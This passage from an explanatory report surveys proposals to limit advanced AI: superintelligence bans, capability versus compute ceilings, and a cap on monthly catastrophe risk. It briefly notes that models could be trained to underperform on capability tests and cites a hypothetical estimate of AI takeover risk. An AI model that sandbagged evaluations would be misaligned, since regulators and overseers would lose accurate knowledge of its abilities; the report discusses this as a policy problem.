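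### Limiting ability or risk instead

In 2026 politicians and companies proposed limits on AI itself. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills for a ban in the United States and Britain. The American bill would create an agency to monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities and set prison terms of up to 20 years for offenders, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning. On 30 November OpenAI called for limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve, on how far AI may surpass people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

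A limit on ability doesn't have to change when the dangerous level of compute does, because a model that can run a major cyberattack is equally dangerous whether it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train. But evaluators can measure a model's abilities only once it is at least partly trained, and companies could train it to do badly on the tests. Finke thinks a limit on ability could work in principle, but chose compute because inspectors can check it more easily. Miotti's treaty and MIRI's agreement combine the two approaches by banning superintelligence outright and using a compute ceiling to stop developers before they reach it.

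AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and suggests limiting the risk itself. Outside assessors with full access to each company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an irreversible disaster, and the government would hold that chance below a maximum, for example about 1% per company per month. If three companies each stayed at that maximum, the combined risk would reach 40% after about seventeen months. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

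The 1% comes from a hypothetical case in which assessors put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at around 40% if the limit applies and the United States still stays ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about the real numbers. Such a limit depends partly on what seems achievable, whereas the planetary boundaries leave cost out. Anyone who finds 1% a month intolerable can at least see what they are rejecting. Assessors would still have to estimate the monthly risk without a settled way of measuring how dangerous the systems are, and the group expects AI companies to press them for lower estimates.
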